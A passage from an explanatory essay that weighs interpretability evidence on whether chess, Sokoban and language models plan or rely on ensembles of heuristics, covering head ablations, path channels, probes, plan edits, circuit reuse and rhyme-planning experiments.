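In longer solutions, L12H12 also matters for the fifth and seventh moves, and seems to carry information from the fifth move's destination back to the first move's. A capture followed by a move elsewhere appears to trigger it, whether this happens on moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. A rule tied to one fixed depth would not behave like this. The head also seems to handle rival lines separately. In positions where Leela gave two first moves about equal probability, L12H12 carried information back along each line without mixing them.

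But even at greater depth, each head's contribution depends on the type of position. L12H12 contributes more when the line ends in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, when it doesn't. In five-move puzzles where the last move returns to the square of the first capture, Leela relies more on L12H17 than on L12H12. A third head, L13H3, has a smaller role and seems to do similar work for other arrangements of squares.

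Someone who thinks Leela plans can point to the reuse across depths and across rival lines. On this view, L12H12 and L12H17 carry the same kind of information, and training happened to divide the cases between them. Someone who favours the ensemble account can reply that the division follows visible features of the position, such as a capture on the square just entered or an exposed king, and that heuristics respond to such features. A stored multi-move pattern might even produce the same evidence. Cruz says he can't tell from his results whether Leela truly plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

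The evidence fits a middle position better than it fits either unified planning or a heuristic ensemble. Leela has look-ahead machinery that works at several depths, but different kinds of tactic rely on different parts of it. That falls short of unified planning as defined here, unless the differing heads feed a common process that nobody has yet isolated. Researchers could look for one directly by selecting whole groups of heads on one type of puzzle and testing the effect of ablating them on another.

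Leela also can't show reuse across goals, because it was trained only to win. Jenner writes in his post on his team's results that any search in Leela would be specific to chess and probably full of chess heuristics. He thinks it quite unlikely that Leela contains a search that someone could redirect to a different goal.

### How the DRC agent builds a route

In Sokoban, researchers can follow the mechanism in much more detail. The DRC agent's internal state consists of 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and identified 59 "path channels", of which 20 track where boxes will go, 10 track where the agent will go and 29 combine several directions. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

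The network draws and extends these arrows with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square.

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the agent, and switch on the first few arrows next to them.
2. Plan extension kernels copy an arrow to the next square in the same direction. Some work forward from the boxes and others work backward from the targets.
3. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a route goes straight on until something blocks it.
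4. Walls and targets add negative numbers that stop the route. The extension kernels can also carry negative numbers back along a blocked route and erase it, which is how the agent backtracks.
5. Where two directions compete on a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.
6. The agent's channels copy the box routes, shifted to the squares where the agent has to stand, and add the walk to each box. A few further channels then pick out the next step.

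When the team edited the box channels to call for a different move, the agent made that move 86.3 percent of the time.

An extension kernel encodes a consequence of an action, since it marks the square a box would reach if the agent pushed it. Each step is a simple local operation, and a critic could call every kernel a heuristic, but Taufeeque and colleagues describe the extension kernel as part of a learned transition model, a model of how actions change the board.

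In the ablations described earlier, erasing some of the path channels hurt the agent far more than erasing an equal number of other channels, which confirms that the path channels matter. But the team ran all of these ablations on the same collection of medium levels, so they don't show whether the channels are reused in different situations. Showing reuse would require choosing the channels on one kind of level, such as narrow corridors, and ablating them on another, such as open rooms with several boxes.

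### What the architecture forces and what it leaves open

Even that experiment would need care, because the DRC agent's architecture guarantees some reuse. The agent is a convolutional network, so it applies the same kernels at every square. A kernel that extends a route in the top left corner also extends routes in the bottom right, whatever the agent learned. Unified planning and a heuristic ensemble both predict reuse across squares with near certainty, so observing it does almost nothing to distinguish them.

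Cases where training could have produced either one shared mechanism or several separate ones are more informative. The weights between channels are one such case, because they can differ, and the agent has several copies of the same method. Each direction has its own channels and kernels, and the kernels that extend the agent's walking routes are separate from those that extend box routes. Damage to the kernels that extend "box right" routes should therefore hurt rightward routes most, even though the method is the same for all four directions.

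Whether this counts as one mechanism depends on the level of description. There are several mechanisms in the weights, but across the whole route they look like parts of one process, because the turn kernels pass activation between directions and the agent's channels take over the box routes. The whole-route description seems more useful for questions about planning. It also shows why a transfer score calculated on very small components could make a unified planner look like an ensemble.

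The agent also divides its plan by time. Some channels mainly hold moves up to about ten steps away, and others hold moves from about ten to fifty steps away. The two kinds of channel handle different parts of one plan, rather than applying separate rules for short and long plans. This division helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, then passes it to the short-term channel.

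To check whether other training runs produce the same design, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and labelled the channels automatically. Across all five networks, this method found an average of about 27 channels for box routes and 7 for the agent's route. All five networks had short-term and long-term channels as well as plan extension kernels, and most showed a clear pattern of directions suppressing each other. The automatic labels are imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7 out of 100 for finding the box and agent channels in the original network. Still, the mechanism is evidently not specific to one training run. Finding it in several networks does not show whether any one network uses it in unrelated situations.

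### Transfer to larger boards

Larger boards are a better test. Convolution lets the kernels run on a board of any size, but it doesn't guarantee that the network can maintain a route over distances that didn't occur in training. The team designed a level in which the agent has to abandon a false route before it finds the right one. The agent solved this level at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40, because the route faded in the network's activations after 10 to 15 squares.

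The team then multiplied the weights that update and maintain the internal state by a constant. The main text gives this constant as 1.4, but according to the appendix, it was 1.2 that let the agent solve the forty-by-forty level. The appendix also shows that with 1.4, the plan on a forty-by-forty version got stuck in a loop and the other activations became chaotic. Multiplying by 1.2 also raised the size of the largest zig-zag level the agent could solve from fifteen by fifteen to twenty-five by twenty-five.

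This is fairly strong evidence against an ensemble of rules that each fit a familiar ten-by-ten layout. Strengthening such rules would not produce a correct route four times as wide as the training boards. The result is easier to explain if the agent already had a method for building routes of any length and only lacked the strength to sustain them.

This evidence comes from only a few hand-built designs, and the agent needed a new readout to choose actions on boards of this size. The team also reports that scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well than scaling the broader set, so the result doesn't single out the plan extension kernels as the cause. A network that repeats purely local rules, like the one that solves mazes by filling in dead ends, would also carry over to larger boards, so transfer to new sizes can distinguish a general procedure from a collection of special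 cases but can't show that the procedure compares plans by their consequences.

### Do language models reuse circuits across tasks?

The DRC agent plays only Sokoban and Leela plays only chess, so neither can show reuse across unrelated domains. Language models could, because the same network might plan a journey, a proof and a dinner. The relevant research is on circuits, which are small parts of a network, usually a set of components and the connections between them, that account for the network's behaviour on one task.

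*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) shows that a circuit can serve tasks that look quite different. In one task, GPT-2 Medium completes a sentence such as "Robert gave a ring to" with the other name mentioned earlier. In the other, it names the colour of one of three objects it has just read about. The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important attention heads, or 78 percent.

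The model got only 49.6 percent of the colour questions right, and some heads that rule out wrong names in the first task gave only a noisy signal in the second. The overlap was close enough that the team could raise accuracy to 93.7 percent by adjusting four heads to behave as they do in the first task. However, the shared job is to pick a word from earlier in the text and copy it, which requires no planning. Reuse is evidence of planning only if the shared components form or evaluate sequences of actions. Reuse is also not universal. The team notes that a circuit for comparing numbers shares essentially no heads or functions with the one for names.

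Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) came closer to the transfer measure in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*. They extracted circuits for ten tasks in five language models. To test task B's circuit on task A, they ran the model on a prompt from A, left the connections in B's circuit unchanged, and replaced the activations on all other connections with those from an altered prompt that had a different answer. They measured how much of the original behaviour survived and divided this by the amount that survived with A's own circuit. This ratio is like the one above, except that it tests whether B's circuit is enough for A, whereas ablation tests whether A needs it.

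Arithmetic circuits stayed similar whether the model read "2 * 1 + 3" or "two times one plus three". They changed when the model had to spell out the same expression instead of calculating it. So the circuits depended more on the ability a task requires than on its wording.

This looks like the reuse across wordings that we would expect from a planner, but Nikankin and colleagues also studied arithmetic and found a bag of heuristics. A heuristic that responds to results between 150 and 180 can work equally well for words and digits once the model has converted both into the same internal quantities. Both accounts therefore predict reuse across wordings, at least when the underlying task is the same, so such reuse is weak evidence for planning.

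Kisako and colleagues also tested problems with a similar structure in different domains. One task was to identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and the other was to find the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence. The circuits for the two tasks remained largely separate. This should lower our expectations that models will reuse one mechanism across planning problems that have only their abstract structure in common.

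Even within a single task, a circuit found on one variant often fails on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter while keeping the task the same. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7 neither did. One task was to recall which object was in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object reproduced 93 percent of the model's behaviour on those questions, but only 27 percent on questions about the eighth.

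Rai and colleagues also extracted a single circuit from a mixture of arithmetic problems and the box task. On a scale where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, it scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task. But the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic, so the single circuit mostly combined two separate mechanisms. A researcher looking for a general planning circuit could be misled in the same way, by pooling route-finding and scheduling problems and extracting one "planning circuit" from a model that handles them with different parts.

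The amount of overlap also depends on what researchers count. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, reports that different grading tasks share many more components than connections between them. A planner and an ensemble could both reuse the same heads while connecting them differently for each task, so overlap in heads alone is weak evidence for either. Shared answer formats can also inflate the overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse between two tasks, but both tasks had yes-or-no answers, so the shared heads might have handled the evidence or only the answer. The paper warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

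None of these studies tests planning, because their tasks (copying, calculating, parsing, recalling and grading) don't require the model to compare sequences of future actions. The planned-word features that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3 are closer to planning, but they concern words the model is about to write. A suitable experiment might use a delivery route and a cooking schedule whose steps depend on one another in the same way. Researchers would identify the components the model uses for each problem separately, then ablate them while the model works on the other problem. They would also need control prompts with the same vocabulary and answer format but nothing to plan, such as a request to repeat the third stop on the route.

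## Does the system replan coherently when something is changed midway?

Researchers can change one fact partway through a problem, without ablating any part of the network, and check whether all the later steps still form a valid route to the goal. If the system is planning, they should. An ensemble of heuristics is more likely to produce steps that don't fit together, especially in situations that were rare in training.

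Researchers can change the world, for example by putting a new wall across the route or forcing a wrong move. They can also leave the world alone and edit the plan representation, the internal state that encodes what the system is going to do. The predictions of the unified-planning and heuristic-ensemble accounts differ more for the second experiment.

### A blocked route under both accounts

In a five-by-five Sokoban room, numbered from the top left, the agent, box and target are all in row 3, in columns 1, 2 and 5 respectively. Three pushes to the right would solve the level, but after the first push, a wall appears in column 4, between the box and the target.

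The box now needs four pushes: up into row 2, right twice, and down onto the target. Before the first push and at each turn, the agent must walk two moves to reach another side of the box. The shortest detour therefore takes 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 moves. A planner should find all ten, including the walks, because each walk is useful only for the push that follows it.

An ensemble might begin in the same way. One rule lowers the score of pushing a box into a wall and another favours going round obstacles, so the agent walks below the box and pushes it up into row 2. But if a third rule favours continuing in the same direction, the agent pushes the box up again, into row 1. The box is now against the outer wall and the agent can't get above it to push it down, so the level is lost. Each move followed from a sensible rule, but together the moves didn't form a workable route.

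A better set of rules would avoid this. An ensemble chooses each move from the current board, so it can complete the detour if it has a good enough rule for each position along the way. The main confound in tests that change the world is therefore that a system can adapt to a new wall without a plan.

Now suppose that, instead of a wall appearing, researchers edit the network's activations so that its plan representation encodes that no box will ever be pushed out of column 4. The board still has a clear route of two pushes. A system that chooses from the board alone should take that route, while a system that acts on its plan should take the longer one.

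A planner might also undo the edit. If it keeps checking its plan against the board, it should find the short route again. Researchers may therefore have to keep applying the edit, and a brief edit that has no effect is only weak evidence against planning.

### How to measure coherence

Many steering experiments count how often an edit changes the next action. The 86.3 percent success rate for the DRC agent's box channels is one such measure. It shows that the channels affect behaviour, but not that the rest of the plan changes to match. An ensemble that picks a suitable move 95 percent of the time, independently at each step, would complete a ten-move detour without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). The better measure is the share of trials in which the whole continuation is legal and reaches the goal.

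A valid continuation can still be wasteful. If L is the number of moves the system takes after the change and L* is the length of the best detour, the excess length is

(L − L*) ÷ L*

In the example, L* is 10, so an agent that takes 14 moves has an excess of 0.4. It would be unfair to compare those 14 moves with the two left on the original route, since that route no longer exists.

Edits to activations also need a control, because any large disturbance might make a system leave its preferred route. Researchers can add a random vector of the same size at the same place and subtract the random vector's success rate from the intended edit's.

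### Wrong turns in Manhattan

The best-known test of forced wrong moves comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan to predict the next turn from the starting intersection, the destination and the turns so far. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, a model trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97 percent of the time.

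The team then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. Without detours, 99 percent of the rides were valid. That fell to 69 percent with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, and to 8 percent with a 10 percent chance.

The training routes average about 38 turns, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides would include at least one. About a third of rides failed, so it seems that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride fail.

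A model trained on random walks through the city was much more robust, with 74 percent of its rides still valid when three in four turns were random. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on synthetic games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. We would expect this from an ensemble, since shortest routes and expert games contain few of the positions that follow a mistake. But a planner with poor knowledge of those positions would also fail there.

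Later work gave a similar result. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports a test on 10,000 routes that a language model trained to navigate had predicted correctly. When the model was forced off course at one point in a route, it chose a valid road as its next step only 11.85 percent of the time.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map of the city inside Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that their models had incoherent maps now looks doubtful for that model. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the signal for one intersection and fed the model a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most on 76.6 percent of the streets they tested, and was among the five that grew most on 93.3 percent.

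They also ran a harsher detour test, which forced the model to take its least likely legal turn three times in four, as long as the destination stayed within reach. The model made an illegal move on 25.6 percent of rides, but a single forced turn disturbed its internal map no more than a turn it chose itself. The problem grew as detours accumulated and left the model far from its destination after many moves, which almost never happened in training. In that situation, the signal for its current intersection weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal moves less likely.

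So a system can fail a detour test because it loses track of where it is, even if its map is good. But this explanation is about the random-walk model, and it doesn't explain why the model trained on shortest routes failed after so little disturbance.

The same study shows how a system could pass the test without planning. To choose among legal turns, the model uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a "goal compass", an internal signal for the direction from the current intersection to the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. After a detour, the compass gives the direction from the new intersection, which would be enough to recover from many wrong turns on a street grid without working out a sequence of future turns.

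### Reading the plan before the agent acts on it

In Sokoban, researchers can read the DRC agent's plan from its activations, so they can check whether later steps change before the agent reaches them. Bush and colleagues trained probes for two concepts, the direction in which the next box will leave a square and the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.

Each concept can also take the value "never". Most squares have this value, so a probe could look accurate by always predicting it. The team therefore calculated a separate F1 score for each direction.

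Probes given the agent's activations for one square scored between 80 and 93 out of 100 on the four box directions, depending on the layer, and between 72 and 84 on the agent's directions. Probes given the raw board scored zero on three of the four directions for both the boxes and the agent. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because the contents of one square give almost no information about what will happen there. A fairer comparison gives both kinds of probe a three-by-three patch. Probes on the agent's activations then scored 92 to 94 on box directions and 85 to 87 on the agent's own directions. Probes on the raw board scored 40 to 42 on box directions and 33 to 35 on the agent's.

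The wider patch helped the raw-board probes far more than it helped the others. This suggests that the agent stores its plan for each square at that square. The probes' outputs can therefore be drawn as arrows on the board and watched as they change.

In one level built to test this, the arrows first lead a box down a corridor to the nearest target. If the agent followed them, the box would block the corridor, and the agent could neither push it further nor reach a second box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaces those arrows. In another level, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes can reach no other target. By the fifth tick, the other box has a route to a different one.

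The second case is closer to what a planner should do, since one box's route changes to allow for what another box needs. An ensemble could do this with a rule against sending two boxes to one target, but it would need something more to choose the right box to redirect.

### Walls that appear and disappear

In five levels, Bush and colleagues also added a wall across a planned route after the agent's first step. Each time, the arrows formed a new route round the wall over the following steps. In one level, the new route went right, down, left and then up. Walls don't move in ordinary Sokoban, so the agent hadn't seen this in training.

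When the team instead removed a wall, which opened a shorter route, the agent switched to the new route in three of five levels and kept to the old one in the other two. The team guesses that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching. By the measures above, the old routes were still valid but now had excess length.

These two failures may be better evidence of a stored plan than the successes. A system that chose afresh from the board at each step would have no old route to keep following. It might still miss the gap for lack of a suitable rule, but then it should also tend to miss the same gap when the level starts with the wall already gone, which would be easy to test.

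The agent draws routes between boxes and targets even when the researchers have removed the agent itself from the board, although it sometimes loses these routes later. Such boards are also very different from anything in its training.

The team selected all of these examples from hand-built levels. The examples show that the agent can rebuild a plan, but not how often it does. Nobody has measured the share of valid continuations over a large random sample of blocked routes.

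### How the agent abandons a blocked route

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how their DRC agent drops a route that leads nowhere. They traced this in the 20×20 version of their false-route level, where a route grows backward from the target.

1. The route reaches a fork, where it can continue upward or turn left. The kernels favour straight routes, so it continues upward.
2. It meets a wall, turns right, and then meets another wall.
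3. The second wall produces a strong negative number, which travels back along the route and weakens the branch at the fork.
4. The other branch takes over, grows, and joins the route coming from the box.

To test this account, the team changed the negative numbers near the second wall to positive ones of the same size. The plan inside the network no longer backtracked and instead ran straight through the wall. The agent can't walk through walls, and the experiment didn't measure what it did next.

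They then searched 512 levels for similar cases, in which part of a route lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Changing the sign of the negative number prevented the loss 85.1 percent of the time in the channels that hold moves far in the future, but only 48.9 percent in the short-term channels, which hold moves coming soon. The team attributes the lower figure to other effects of negative numbers in the short-term channels, such as suppressing rival directions and preventing pushes that would make the level unsolvable.

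Coherent replanning requires that an obstacle can change a decision many squares away, and backtracking shows how this can happen. An ensemble that finishes in one pass has no obvious way to do this, but repeated local rules can, as when they solve a maze by filling in its dead ends. The DRC agent differs from the maze example in that the erased squares represent future pushes, and erasing them lets the agent choose another sequence of pushes.

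The agent's choice of route is still sometimes erratic. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make it switch plans for reasons unrelated to which plan is better. A planner that compared routes by their outcomes should ignore such changes.

### Editing the plan itself

Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's plan without changing the board. A probe contains a vector of 32 numbers for each value of its concept, such as "left" or "never". Adding a value's vector to the agent's activations at a square should make the agent represent that value there.

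They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Each set consisted of 25 designs, rotated and reflected. Without any edit, the agent takes the short route. They added the vector for "never" to every square of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level using the long route. For comparison, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

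| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors do surprisingly well, probably because there are only two options and spoiling the short one can be enough to send the agent down the other. Their results also vary, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's path. The trained vectors still do clearly better, especially at the last layer.

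This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan that the probes decode. A system that chose its moves from the board alone would have ignored the edits, since the short option was visibly open throughout. Because success required solving the level, the test also covers everything the agent did after the edit.

This result is weaker evidence that the agent replans. The team repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the short path stayed ruled out. Without that edit, success fell, much further for the agent's path than for the box's route. Once the agent has entered a long path and can't turn back to the short one, it has few decisions left to make, and simple rules for following a path might be enough to complete it.

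Replanning matters more in a different set of levels. In each one, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. The obvious first push puts the nearer box on its target and seals the corridor. The agent failed all 200 levels when it acted at once, but solved most of them when it had time to think. In a similar set with corridors of four lengths, from 2 to 14 squares, it needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively to solve at least half the levels. Longer solutions took more computation, as we would expect if the agent was planning.

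Bush and colleagues then tried to replace the thinking time with an edit to the agent's plan. In one version, they edited only the square at the corridor's mouth, so that the agent planned to step through it into the corridor, and left the plan for the box alone. This edit was highly successful at the second layer. The agent pushed the box out of the way instead of onto the target, then solved the level. Editing the box's direction at that layer worked no better than random vectors, but at the third layer it worked better than editing the square. The researchers suggest that the agent detects conflicts between parts of its plan at the second layer or just after.

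Here, a change to one part of the plan made the agent revise another part to fit. A rule such as "don't push a box onto a square you are about to walk through" could produce the same revision, because the box and the edited square are next to each other. Ruling that out would require an edit far from the step that depends on it. For example, researchers could redirect one box to a target that another box needs on the far side of the board, and check whether the second box's route changes before the agent moves.

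Taufeeque and colleagues started the agent with two partial routes from one box to one target in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and didn't hold the edit in place afterwards. When both routes were two squares short of completion, the agent finished both and then chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter lacked two, it chose the shorter. So the agent correctly completed an inserted plan but didn't choose between the routes by their length. This is coherent replanning with poor evaluation, although the evidence comes from a single hand-built level.

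There is less evidence from chess. Cruz found that corrupting one line of play often makes Leela switch to another, but this fits both unified planning and a heuristic ensemble, because lowering the best move's score is enough to make the second-best move win.

### Errors inserted into written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning can also be changed midway. Bush and colleagues compare the DRC agent's revised plans to the "aha moments" of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to do such reasoning mainly by reinforcement learning, which sometimes corrects itself partway through a solution. Those corrections are spontaneous, so a more controlled test would insert an error into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there.

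Suppose a model has to work out when a cake will be ready. It goes into the oven at 3:00, bakes for 40 minutes, cools for 20 and takes 10 to ice, so the answer is 4:10. After the model has written that the baking ends at 3:40, a researcher changes this to 3:50. Three continuations are especially informative:

- The model returns to 3:40, recalculates the later times and answers 4:10. It has found the error and repaired everything that depended on it.
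- It writes that the cooling ends at 4:10 and answers 4:20. The steps fit together, but the model hasn't checked them against the question.
- It writes that the cooling ends at 4:10 and then answers 4:10. The answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the steps, so the model probably got it some other way.

Scoring only the final answer would rate the first and third continuations equally, although only the first shows coherent repair, so the test has to score every step after the change. It also needs a control in which the researcher inserts a harmless change of the same length, such as a rewording, to measure how much any interruption disturbs the model.

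Even a perfect repair would be hard to interpret. The model's input includes the original question as well as the inserted error, so the model can work the problem out again from the question each time it writes a word, and could recover without following a plan. The test also changes the written plan and the model's input at the same time, since they are the same text. Editing a planned rhyme inside a language model avoids this problem because it changes only the activations and leaves the text the same.

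## Do language models plan a later word, or choose it only when they reach it?

Rhyme is the best-tested case of editing a plan inside a language model. To complete a rhyming couplet, a model has to end the second line on a word that makes sense and rhymes with the end of the first. It could choose that word before it starts the line and write towards it. It could also write the line one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end, which researchers call improvisation. Either method can produce a good couplet, so we can't tell from the finished couplet which one the model used.

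### A rabbit at the line break

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provided the evidence that started this line of research. It studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic says in a plain-language account that its researchers had guessed the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

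The team traced the choice of "rabbit" with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each affect several later layers. An important part of the choice happened at the line break. A language model processes a line break much like a word, so it has activations there before it writes the second line. There, features for the closing sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped raise that word's score at the end of the second line.

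To check this, the team suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. They tried this edit at one position after another, and it changed the final word only at the line break.

The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. They did this by activating features for comparisons, which tend to be active before phrases such as "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a line without "like": "His hunger was a powerful habit".

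Finally, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time. In one poem, the model had originally followed an opening line about moonlight with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The meadow is better evidence of planning than the word "green". If the edit had merely forced a word onto the end of an improvised line, we might expect something like "Illuminating the peaceful green". Almost any strong push towards a word can make a model say it, whether or not the model plans, so the new ending alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The earlier words should change to suit the new ending only if the model uses the target word while writing them.

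A "rabbit" feature might also change those words by raising the scores of all the words people associate with rabbits, without steering the line toward a particular ending. In another of the 25 poems, the pages of some books "hop and bounce like a rabbit", and association could explain the hopping. Association explains "like a" in the carrot poem less well, because that phrase has no special connection with rabbits.

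The 70 percent figure shows that Haiku can use a target that researchers put into it, but it doesn't measure how often the model plans its own rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may have missed some features, or that the model may not always plan.

### Turning the idea into criteria

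Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it meets two conditions, which they call forward and backward planning. Forward planning means that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. Backward planning means that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word.

Their example of the difference is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model would be planning forward if it represented "Austin" as soon as it read "Texas", and if removing that representation stopped it from saying "Austin" later. But it can write "is" without representing "Austin", so the earlier words don't prepare for the answer.

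Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed a test that software can largely carry out. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features much as transcoders do. A feature counts as planning if it meets two criteria:

1. Future-token encoding: the feature pushes towards a token (a word, part of a word or symbol) that the model will write later, and that token is among the ones it promotes most.
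2. Precursor influence: subtracting the feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the later one, and removes the later one from the output.

If a feature meets the first criterion but affects the output only immediately before the later token, the paper calls the case improvisation. It labels a case "can't say" if the later token already appears in the prompt or the edit turns the output into nonsense.

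They ran the test on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, using the same carrot line. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but no feature met both criteria. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step.

On short programming tasks, the same model planned some tokens ahead and improvised others. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item. When it wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature for "1" was already active. The model needed that "1" eight tokens later to pick out the second item, because Python counts from zero. With the feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the "1".

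This is reasonable evidence that the coming "1" influenced the comma. But the second criterion is less demanding than it looks, because one changed token can be enough to satisfy all three parts. Once the model has closed the bracket, there is no place for the "1". The criterion also doesn't test whether the original tokens made the later one more likely, which is the main point of backward planning.

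### An accountant one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task uses sentences like the one about financial records, where the model should write "an" because the word after it is "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, and accuracy rose with size for the two in between.

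The smaller models sometimes worked out the later word without making the earlier words agree with it. In a similar task about counting dogs, models below 14 billion parameters could find the answer but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

To test whether the "accountant" features were responsible for "an", Hanna and Ameisen set features like these to zero in cases the models had got right, and the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in cases the models had got wrong, the probability rose sharply, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither edit made much difference when the right answer was "a", probably because "a" is the models' default and needs no plan.

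The "accountant" feature might instead promote "an" directly because the two have similar directions in the network's activations, without the model working back from the noun to its article. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again while holding all other features fixed, which left only the direct effects. These were much weaker, and boosting the features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore seems to pass through other features that promote "a" or "an".

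The model might still be treating "an accountant" as a single long word, though the dog example makes this less plausible, since "is 1 dog left" is hardly a fixed expression. But the whole plan is one word long, and the model could act on it with a rule such as "if the coming noun starts with a vowel, say 'an'".

### The same models on couplets

Couplets require a longer plan, and here the Qwen-3 models did much less planning. Hanna and Ameisen had them complete couplets from 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60 percent of the time. In the larger models, the transcoder features showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Later, features that detect the approaching end of the line seemed to cause the model to look back at the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

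Researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, so the models plan ahead.

The test for backward planning used two versions of the second line, one the model had written with the edit and one it had written without it, each with the last word removed. The edit stayed on while the model finished both. If the line written with the edit had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to finish that line with it. It was about equally likely to produce the rhyme from either line.

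The larger models showed some planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". The results depended heavily on how strongly they boosted the features, and few outputs were coherent and both contained the word and prepared for it.

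### Information at the line break that models don't use

Haiku's plan appeared at the line break, so later teams looked for one there in open models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line, using models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word after it. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

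On ordinary text, similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on how common each word is. So language models don't always carry the kind of information found at the line break. A model might still gather that information at the line break by attending to the rhyming word, and then never use it.

Activation patching can test whether a model plans a later word. Ma and Rui used pairs of poems whose first lines differ only in their last word, for example "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, either at the last word or at the line break, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". In one successful edit, the second line ended with "someone would appear".

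The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the line break. Ma and Rui redirected up to 63 percent of its lines by patching the line break one layer at a time. Patching the last word became much less effective at around layer 30, just as patching the line break became more effective, so the model seems to move the information from the last word to the line break.

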